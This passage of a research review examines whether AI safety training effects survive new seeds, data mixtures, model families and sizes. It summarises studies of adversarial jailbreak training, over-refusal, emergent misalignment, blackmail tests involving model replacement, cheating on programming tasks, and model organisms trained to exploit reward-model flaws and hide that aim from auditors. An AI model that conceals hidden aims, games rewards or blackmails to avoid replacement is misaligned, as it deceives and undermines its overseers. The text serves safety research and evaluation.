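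Smaller models take much less compute to train. A one-billion-parameter DataDecide model was trained on 100 billion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion, so by the formula $C \approx 6ND$ the smaller model needed about a fifteenth of the compute. At the same efficiency, that is around 1,000 A100-hours. At the smaller size, the nine base models in the 36-model panel described earlier would together take less compute than a single 7-billion-parameter run. If the variation between runs were the same at both sizes, the 12 base models needed to get the standard error down to 1 point would take about 12,000 A100-hours at the smaller size and over 180,000 at the larger one.

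### Rare bad runs

A panel large enough to estimate an average effect can still miss a failure that happens in only a few runs. If a share $p$ of all runs would turn out bad, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs after $n$ clean ones:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs, no bad ones | Bad runs could still make up as much as |
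|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The Greek study shows how easily a panel can miss such failures. Two of its runs scored about 76 and the third collapsed to 68.7, so the researchers suspected an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. If one run in three collapses, a panel of three seeds would miss the failure about 30% of the time. But one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

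The bound depends on the number of training runs, and testing more prompts or checkpoints from those runs does not lower it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about an outcome that never occurred in eight runs. It reports an upper limit of 36.9% on the outcome's rate, slightly higher than the formula above gives, because it uses a two-sided interval.

Running a small fine-tuning job 59 times is feasible, but pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model 59 times would take about 900,000 A100-hours. Post-training one base model 59 times takes far less compute, but even if every run is clean, the result only puts an upper bound on how often post-training goes wrong on that base model.

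## Do safety effects survive a new seed or a new data mixture?

Two safety studies from 2026 repeated their training runs with two or three seeds, which is enough to confirm only large effects. In both, the main safety gains were much larger than the differences between seeds, but some smaller effects, especially on over-refusal, were not. Changing the training data has had less predictable results. Models trained on different text can refuse equally often after one stage of training, yet their refusal rates can fall by very different amounts in the next.

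### Three seeds of an adversarial training method

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, and the defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. In this kind of training, the attacker tends to settle on a few tricks that work, and the defender tends to forget how to resist older ones. DACE rewards the attacker for using rare combinations of 12 risk categories and 10 styles. It also stores successful attacks and replays them to the defender later. Yu and colleagues compared it with MAGIC, an earlier method that has neither feature.

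Each method has three training runs with different seeds, all starting from the same finished assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the MAGIC runs is the published one, and they trained the other two themselves. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over each method's three runs, in percent.

| Measure | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 19.7 ± 1.6 | 6.9 ± 0.7 |
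| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 5.4 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 0.1 |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.2 ± 0.5 | 94.1 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions followed, IFEval | 81.8 ± 0.7 | 81.7 ± 0.4 |

In Yu and colleagues' figures, the main safety gaps are about 3 to 10 times the larger standard deviation across seeds. That is less than the one to two orders of magnitude they claim, but it is still clear evidence of a difference. On WildJailbreak, a 95% interval for the gap is roughly 10 to 16 points, and the worst DACE run (7.6%) did better than the best MAGIC run (18.1%).

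The differences on XSTest and IFEval are well within seed noise. XSTest scores vary so little between runs that three runs per method are enough to rule out a gap of much more than a point. The original assistant answered 94.0% of the harmless prompts, so neither method seems to have increased over-refusal on this test.

The spread across seeds also helps in judging results that Yu and colleagues got from single runs. To find out which part of DACE matters, they started from MAGIC and added the parts one at a time. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 19.8% to 17.8% with replay, then to 15.0% with the grid, and to 6.8% with the reward for variety. If results at each step have a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds, as MAGIC's did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The first two drops, of 2.0 and 2.8 points, could therefore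 easily be chance, while the last, of 8.2 points, is nearly four times that standard deviation.

The choice of judge matters more here than the seed. All these scores come from Qwen3Guard, the classifier that also supplied the reward during training. Yu and colleagues rescored one DACE run with two judges not used in training, WildGuard and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared it with MAGIC's published scores from the same judges. DACE's attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 6.8% to 25.7% with both judges. MAGIC's rate was 46.7% with WildGuard and 26.2% with GPT-4o, so the gap grew to 21 points under WildGuard but shrank to half a point under GPT-4o. DACE still had the lower attack success rate in 22 of 24 comparisons across benchmarks, judges and two starting models. The ranking therefore looks sound, but the three seeds show only that the size of the gap is stable when measured with Qwen3Guard.

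### Two seeds and a narrow refusal boundary

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach a model to refuse requests for political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA, mostly on refusals the model had written when instructed to refuse. In one version, training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate from 9.5% to 84.8% on prompts it was meant to refuse, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest's harmless prompts. They therefore tried adding various kinds of harmless examples to the training data.

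Their main results use one seed. They repeated three of the training recipes with a second seed and compared each recipe's two runs after each of 12 passes through the data. The table shows the largest difference on each measure.

| Measure | Largest difference between seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on three general benchmarks | 2.3 |
| Refusal of the harmful prompt in a boundary pair | 3.1 |
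| Refusal of the targeted political prompts | 4.1 |
| Refusal of the harmless prompt in a boundary pair | 6.5 |
| Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | 8.0 |

A boundary pair is two prompts on the same subject, one asking for facts and the other for something like propaganda. Over-refusal, shown in the last two rows, varied most.

These are the largest differences in 35 comparisons, so two runs will usually differ by less. But the comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs, too few to estimate the spread well. Some of the XSTest difference is sampling noise, because the test has only 250 harmless prompts and the models answered at a temperature of 0.6. At an over-refusal rate of 15%, the difference between two runs could have a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points from sampling alone. The 6.5-point difference on the boundary pairs is more likely to come from training, because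 there are 1,539 of these pairs.

Two seeds are enough to separate firm findings from doubtful ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless boundary prompts to the training data cut over-refusal on new boundary pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, a drop more than four times the largest seed difference. Refusal of the harmful prompts in those pairs also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The size of this 4.2-point drop is uncertain because a new seed can produce a difference of 3.1 points. It is more credible that the added prompts lower refusal at least somewhat, since a similar addition lowered it by about 3 points in another Qwen recipe and about 4 points in a different model.

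López-Ávila and colleagues also took a general set of harmless examples and replaced the answers, which another model had written, with Qwen's own. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. That drop alone would be weak evidence, because results differed by up to 8 points between seeds, but over-refusal also fell from 25.2% to 4.4% in a second recipe.

Chang and colleagues likewise found that over-refusal was the measure most sensitive to a new post-training seed. But over-refusal barely varied in DACE, perhaps because the training directly penalises refusing harmless requests and the rate was already only about 6%.

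### Testing more prompts instead of retraining

Some studies report very small p-values that do not reflect any variation between training runs. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tries to get models to give safe but useful answers to sensitive prompts instead of refusing. The model rewrites the prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the revised answers teaches the model to give such answers directly. Another model judges which of two answers is more helpful.

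For the fine-tuned models, Manoranjan and colleagues compared results prompt by prompt, using a bootstrap and McNemar's test. McNemar's test takes the prompts on which only one method succeeds and checks whether chance could explain how they divide between the two methods. Nearly all the comparisons gave p < 0.001. For the version without fine-tuning, they divided the test prompts into three equal parts and ran a t-test across the parts. All three parts test the same model, so their results don't show variation across seeds, even though they can look like results from three seeds in a table.

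Like the confidence intervals in *SafeEvo*, these tests account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. Sampling more answers from the same fine-tuned model would not change that.

Suppose, for example, that a fine-tuned model gives the better answer on 45% of 800 prompts and the worse one on 35%, with ties on the rest. A prompt-by-prompt test gives p ≈ 0.002 for this 10-point margin. But if the margin varied between fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a method with no average benefit would still produce a margin of at least 10 points, in either direction, in about a third of runs.

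### Six endings to one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues forked six branches from one checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the branch trained on safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests, the branch trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5%, and the other four had similar rates. At this point, the refusal training appeared to have worked equally well after all six kinds of text.

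During the next stage, preference optimisation for helpfulness, the web branch fell 32.2 points to about 57% and the safety branch fell 24.0 points to about 64%. Lu and colleagues did not train versions without the refusal examples, so the experiment shows how well refusal lasted on each branch but not what effect those examples had.

The gap between the web and safety branches varied by benchmark. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, the web branch lost 11.7 points and the safety branch lost 8.4. On XSTest's harmful prompts, they lost 51.9 and 35.7 points.

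The same contrast appeared when Lu and colleagues changed the later training. In one variation, they took the preferences from human votes on Chatbot Arena instead of from AI ratings. In two others, they replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. They also repeated the original comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family.

| Later training | Refusal lost, web branch (points) | Refusal lost, safety branch (points) |
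|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation, AI ratings | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference optimisation, human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference optimisation on Pythia-1B, AI ratings | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The arithmetic results rule out the explanation that the safety branch keeps its refusals because it learns less from later training. Both branches reached about the same accuracy on each task (59.4% and 58.7% on greatest common divisors, for example). On Pythia, the safety branch refused less than the web branch at the start (79.6% against 84.3%) but more at the end (69.1% against 59.0%).

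Training on the safety text last, after the filtered web pages, helped on AdvBench and BeaverTails, two sets of harmful prompts, as well as on XSTest. In that order, preference optimisation lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench and 25.2 on BeaverTails. In the opposite order, it lowered refusal by 12.7 and 44.2 points, so the web pages seem to have undone most of the protection.

The type of text matters too. One branch was trained on text about how AI systems should behave, which contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. It is therefore unlikely that the models just memorised ways of refusing. The safety text consisted largely of harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers, and Lu and colleagues suspect that refusals grounded in such reasoning are harder to remove. But they could not confirm a mechanism. Preference optimisation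 changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, and the researchers found no clear difference in how the models represent refusal internally.

The safety branch also kept more of its over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are harmless or borderline but look dangerous, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's. That gap is larger than its average advantage of 9.3 points across five test sets, so the text seems to have preserved refusal in general, not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier that scored the content of the answers showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the branches. The extra over-refusal may not occur in every model, because the two Pythia branches over-refused equally often (37.8% and 37.7%).

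Across the three post-training seeds, the difference between the web and safety branches after preference optimisation had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 10 points for the difference. That interval only accounts for variation between post-training runs on the same two base models, not for variation from repeating the final 500 million tokens with the documents in a different order or from a new pretraining run before the fork.

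The Pythia result suggests that the protection carries over to another pretraining run, but the advantage was 14.8 points on Pythia and 8.2 on OLMo. The two models differ in data, architecture and seed, and any of these could explain the gap. A cleaner test would fork both branches from each of several pretraining runs that share a recipe, using, for example, DataDecide's one-billion-parameter models.

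The evidence that the safety branch's advantage fades with longer pretraining is uneven. The advantage fell from 9.1 points at the earliest fork to 3.0 at the middle one, but the 95% interval for the middle value runs from about −8 to +14. That range includes both zero and 9.1, so the middle result is compatible with no effect and with no fading.

At the last fork, after 4 trillion tokens, the safety branch ended slightly behind the web branch on two of the three benchmarks, and both branches refused nearly everything on the third. At the earliest fork, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

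### Discussion of AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the data from the beginning of pretraining. It tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave when told that it is an AI assistant. The study compared four variants of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage with longer, higher-quality documents.

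The baseline used unfiltered text. The second variant used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other documents from the same corpus replaced what was removed. The last two variants added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, to the unfiltered text. In one variant these documents showed AI systems choosing misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, and in the other they showed AI systems choosing aligned actions.

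The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to test whether the effect generalized. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

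| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate far more than removing AI discussion did, and it worked just as well on the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others.

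All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which included safety examples. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model with aligned examples on 9%. Most of the advantage therefore survived post-training. The effect of the misaligned examples reversed, so that model now chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if the model has already seen it often.

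The error bars on these rates cover eight versions of the prompt, with different wording and answer orders, and show that the results don't depend on one phrasing. The main comparison has only one model for each variant, so it can't show how much the rates would change with a second pretraining run. A run takes about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so training two more seeds for each of the four variants would add about 160,000 GPU-hours.

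Without repeated runs, we can still estimate how much variation between runs it would take to explain each result by chance. The 36-point difference between the baseline and the model with aligned examples would be surprising unless individual runs had a standard deviation of about 13 points. A standard deviation of about 2 points would be enough to explain the 6-point rise from misaligned examples. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.7 points between base models trained on the same data. The comparison is loose because they measured failures on jailbreak prompts in smaller models, but it suggests that the benefit of aligned examples is real and that the harm from misaligned ones may be due to chance.

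Tice and colleagues also added the aligned examples to filtered text, and the model trained on this mixture performed about as well as the one trained on unfiltered text with the aligned examples. The benefit therefore appeared with two different data mixtures, which partly makes up for the lack of additional seeds.

Adding the aligned examples only during midtraining gave most of the benefit, and repeating only that stage would take much less compute than repeating the whole run. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, one midtraining run takes about 2,000 H100-hours, so ten would use as much as one complete run, although all ten would share the same pretraining run.

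## Do safety effects survive a new model family or a larger model?

Some safety effects have carried over to other model families. It is usually unclear why an effect survived or disappeared, because the families differ in many ways at once and most comparisons include only one training run of each model.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) ran one such test. It took the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved AI systems and tried them on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

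### Aligned examples in an OpenAI model

The experiment had three runs, all starting from the same pretrained model. One run trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI faces a choice and takes the aligned action. Another trained on 230,000 documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action, and the third skipped this step. All three models then had the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

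On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model with aligned examples did best of the three and the one with misaligned examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on the textbook questions, which are less like the training documents.

The three runs did not keep this order on seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic and of willingness to blackmail someone who threatens to replace the model. The aligned and misaligned runs scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned run did better on blackmail, but the misaligned run did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three runs' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which check for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible programming problems.

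On the questions that Tice and colleagues used as tests, the effect carried over from their small open model to a commercial model from a different family. But within the commercial model, it did not spread from those questions to chats and agentic tasks. Tice and colleagues have no results on chats or agentic tasks, so their own model might have failed there too. We therefore can't attribute the failure to the change of family or size.

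The smaller gaps on the multiple-choice questions have several possible causes. The OpenAI model differed from the models of Tice and colleagues in family and probably in size, read the documents only after pretraining, and had reasoning training instead of preference optimisation. All three of its runs also scored much higher than those models, which left less room for a difference. Unequal ability is an unlikely cause, because the three runs scored about the same on tests of science and programming. Reasoning training may have hidden a weak effect, since it changed the scores on the chat and agentic tests more than the documents did, but the experiment did not compare it with any other kind of post-training.

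With one run per condition, chance is also hard to exclude. If the documents had no effect, three runs would still finish in the expected order one time in six. The multiple-choice result is more credible than those odds alone would make it, because it repeats an earlier finding. The chat results are mixed, but variation between runs could be obscuring a small benefit.

Both treated runs did at least as well as the untreated one on every chat test, even though half the documents showed misbehaviour. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model. A control run trained on the same amount of unrelated text would show whether the result came from the subject or just from the extra training. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested, which OpenAI did not measure.

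An experimenter could test whether the model family matters, without any new training, by running the public chat tests on Tice and colleagues' models. If those models also failed to generalise, the change of family would not be needed to explain the results. If they did generalise, the next step would be to give both families the same post-training, with several seeds.

### Emergent misalignment in eight models

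Most tests across model families cover harmful interventions, because fine-tuning a downloaded model to misbehave costs little. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advocating the eradication of humanity.

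*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly eight open-weight models react to fine-tuning. Its benchmark, EMERGE, fine-tunes each model with LoRA on each of 13 datasets and then tests for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It leaves out test questions from the same subject area as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice isn't scored on whether it gives more of it.

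If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, EMERGE measures the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives $\Delta = 0.5$. Each model's susceptibility is an average of these values over the behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Susceptibility | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
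| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

The models differ widely, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to family. Ministral and Llama have one model each, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the family or just that model. Among the Qwen and Gemma models, family predicts little. The three Qwen models range from 0.001 to 0.236 and the three Gemma models from 0.079 to 0.220, but the family averages are close (0.145 and 0.172).

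Size does not explain the ranking either. In the fairest comparisons, between models of the same generation, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models are almost tied, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models differ by only 0.04.

Each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset has a single fine-tuning run. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, and Domingues and colleagues say the intervals don't include variation between seeds. The intervals are narrow, about ±0.006 for the two smaller Gemma models, so nearly all neighbouring models in the table look clearly separated.

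Suppose the result for one model on one dataset varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that variation were independent across the 13 datasets, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Ministral would still be clearly more susceptible than Llama, but seed variation alone could explain the order of the four models between 0.197 and 0.236. More fine-tuning seeds could settle that order, but only Ministral's developer could test whether a model pretrained again with the same recipe would be equally susceptible.

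EMERGE also has matched control models for 12 of the datasets, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely became more misaligned, so the bad answers must be responsible for most of the effect. Each control shares a seed with its counterpart, which gives both models the same starting point. Domingues and colleagues argue that the difference therefore can't come from training randomness, but that claim is too strong, because a different seed could still change how much misalignment the bad answers cause.

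### The same settings can be a different treatment

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The other 48 use a mechanism similar to Mamba, which LoRA left unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may therefore have had less influence on this model than on the others. Fine-tuning all the weights would test this explanation.

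Weak fine-tuning could partly explain the result for Gemma-4-31B too. The last column of the table shows that six models lost 11 to 27 points of coherence, while the two least susceptible models lost less than one. But fine-tuning did raise Gemma-4-31B's deception score by 0.425.

How well a model learns the bad data matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment mostly rose as training error fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and data, but none produced a model that was clearly better behaved and had learned the data equally well.

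EMERGE trains every model for one pass through the data at the same learning rate. A model that learns slowly under those settings would look resistant, although it might be just as susceptible after more training. A fairer comparison would train each model until it had learned the data equally well. Error per token, the usual measure, isn't comparable between families that split text into tokens differently, so the experimenter would need a measure such as error per character.

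At the other end of the ranking, Ministral lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. A less capable model gives more wrong answers, which can count as hallucination or deception.

Despite these problems, one pattern recurs across all four families, with deception rising by at least 0.33 in seven of the eight models. The increase in percentage points was smaller because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the test questions before fine-tuning. This repeated increase is better evidence for a general effect than any single model's place in the ranking.

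The choice of test can also hide an effect. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions but raised discrimination on EMERGE by an average of 0.18. A replication on a new model family would have missed this increase if it had used only the eight questions.

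### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

The clearest example of a result that depended on the choice of model comes from mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards by coin toss instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, still rose 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers.

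When Shao and colleagues repeated this with Llama and OLMo models, useless rewards nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it. They also tested two published training methods that use little or no correct feedback. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on other families. Many studies had relied mainly on Qwen, so their improvements could have come from the model rather than the method.

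Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before any reinforcement learning, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

To test whether the habit of writing code mattered, Shao and colleagues skipped the training and made the models begin every answer with a statement that they would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even within the Qwen family, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The effect therefore depended on whether a model already wrote useful code, which its family alone does not determine.

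In theory, random rewards should cancel out, because they are as likely to encourage an answer as to discourage it. Shao and colleagues attribute their effect to clipping in the training algorithm, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, performance improved with some seeds and worsened with others, apparently by chance.

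Other researchers think the gains come from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch from reasoning to recall in particular layers of the network.

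But memory can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) distinguishes memory from skill, because Qwen and Llama models both do well on some tasks that show no sign of leaked answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and calculated that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything. They think stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for a random reward to encourage. However, they also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the earlier gains to details of the algorithms and tests.

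*Probe with Participation Trophies* later kept model family and size constant by applying random rewards to different checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. It tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points at the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, and by 26.8 points at a checkpoint trained on another 5 billion tokens from a midtraining mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. The larger increase came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

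The average change with random rewards on OLMo ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 checkpoints from midtraining, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Someone who ran the test once could have concluded that the family responds to random rewards or that it does not, depending on the checkpoint and seed. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of the effect an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

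A random version of the treatment is therefore a useful control when testing a safety fix in every model family. If a model refuses more harmful requests after training on random rewards, a similar improvement after training on a real safety reward is only weak evidence that the safety reward itself caused it.

### Do small models predict larger ones?

Developers often want to test a fix on small models and use the results to make a decision about a large one. Magnusson and colleagues used DataDecide to measure how often this works for choosing pretraining data. Their measure, decision accuracy, considers every pair of data mixtures and counts how often small models pick the same winner as large ones:

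$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $\hat y$ is a small model's score and $y$ is the average score of three one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture. Guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the comparisons right, using about 2% of the compute per model. The 25 mixtures form 300 pairs, so about 60 comparisons were wrong. The measure counts a mistake between two nearly equal mixtures the same as one between mixtures whose scores differ widely.

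Ranking the mixtures at one small size fails when one mixture is better for small models and another is better for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit a curve to results from several sizes and extend it to larger ones. These methods could in principle predict such a crossover, but none led to better decisions than ranking at one small size with the same compute.

The 80% figure is for an average over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and some of those tests are much easier to predict than others. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, only unfinished checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter target models themselves did much better than chance. A test is easier to predict when scores differ widely between mixtures and little between seeds.

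Changing the measure can make small models better predictors of larger ones. Small models rarely solve programming problems, so their accuracy is almost useless for choosing the best data mixture for programming. Using the probability they give to the correct solution instead raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%. A comparable measure for safety might be the probability a model gives to a refusal, but someone would first have to show that it predicts what larger models do.

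These results do not establish that small models can predict safety in large ones, partly because safety scores may be noisier relative to the differences between mixtures. Chang and colleagues found a 23% error rate for single-model comparisons at one size, so a single small run per mixture could be expected to get at most about 77% of such comparisons right, even if size made no difference. Several small runs per mixture would raise that limit.

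A developer who tests a safety fix also needs to know whether its effect changes with model size, which decision accuracy does not measure. If 25 data mixtures kept the same safety ranking at every size, decision accuracy would be 100%, but the fix could still lower the rate of harmful answers by ten percentage points in small models and have no effect in large ones. The developer has to train models with and without the fix at several sizes and compare the fix's effect at each size.

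Some safety problems also can't appear in small models. A one-billion-parameter model that can't carry out a long task won't sabotage one, so a fix for sabotage would have nothing to improve. In a milder case, random rewards took longer to help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than the 7-billion-parameter version and helped it less on a harder test, so testing only the small model would have underestimated the effect.

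DataDecide uses models with 150 million parameters to predict results at only one billion, about a sevenfold increase, and all its models have the same design and ratio of training tokens to parameters. Present-day assistants are much larger and have far more post-training, so the 80% figure may not hold for them.

Chang and colleagues released post-trained models at three sizes, which are a starting point for measuring decision accuracy on refusals. Measuring it for a safety fix would take more work, because each model would need a counterpart trained with the fix, and the fix would have to be equally strong at every size.

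## Can models with planted flaws test a fix or an auditing tool?

When no available model has the problem a fix is meant to solve, researchers can train one to have it. A model deliberately given a known flaw is called a model organism. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who leads a stress-testing team at Anthropic, compares model organisms to mice that biologists deliberately infect to try out treatments.

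Testers can also use planted flaws to check auditing tools, which look for hidden problems in a model. If a tool finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may have no hidden flaw or the tool may have missed one. With a planted flaw, the tester knows what the tool should find and can count the misses. To count false alarms as well, the tester needs matched models without the flaw.

The results of such tests often depend on how the flaw got into the model. A tool can succeed on one model and fail on another with the same flaw, so testers need panels of models with planted flaws too.

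### Building and matching organisms

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of building a model organism. The team copied an earlier model by Marks and colleagues. That model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed flaws of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
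2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and used preference optimisation to favour the answers that exploited the most flaws. They left five flaws out of this stage.
3. An automated attacker tried to make the model reveal its aim, and further preference optimisation favoured answers that concealed it.
4. They checked that the model also exploited the five flaws left out of the second stage, and that it almost never revealed its aim under questioning.

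Two auditing techniques that sometimes worked on the original model almost always failed on the copy. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the original's hidden aim by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, which worked in 1.2% of samples, or continue a text about "the assistant", which worked in 11.4%. With 100 samples per technique, a true rate of 1.2% would produce no successes about 30% of the time, so only the difference for the second technique is clear. It could come from the base model or from the training, since the copy was trained with preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning.

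Experimenters who compare ways of planting a flaw also have to match how often the organisms show it, because a frequent flaw is easier to notice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured the share of answers that showed the flaw on prompts meant to trigger it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms with the same flaw showed it about equally often on one set of prompts, then checked the rates on another set. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of a reference organism's.

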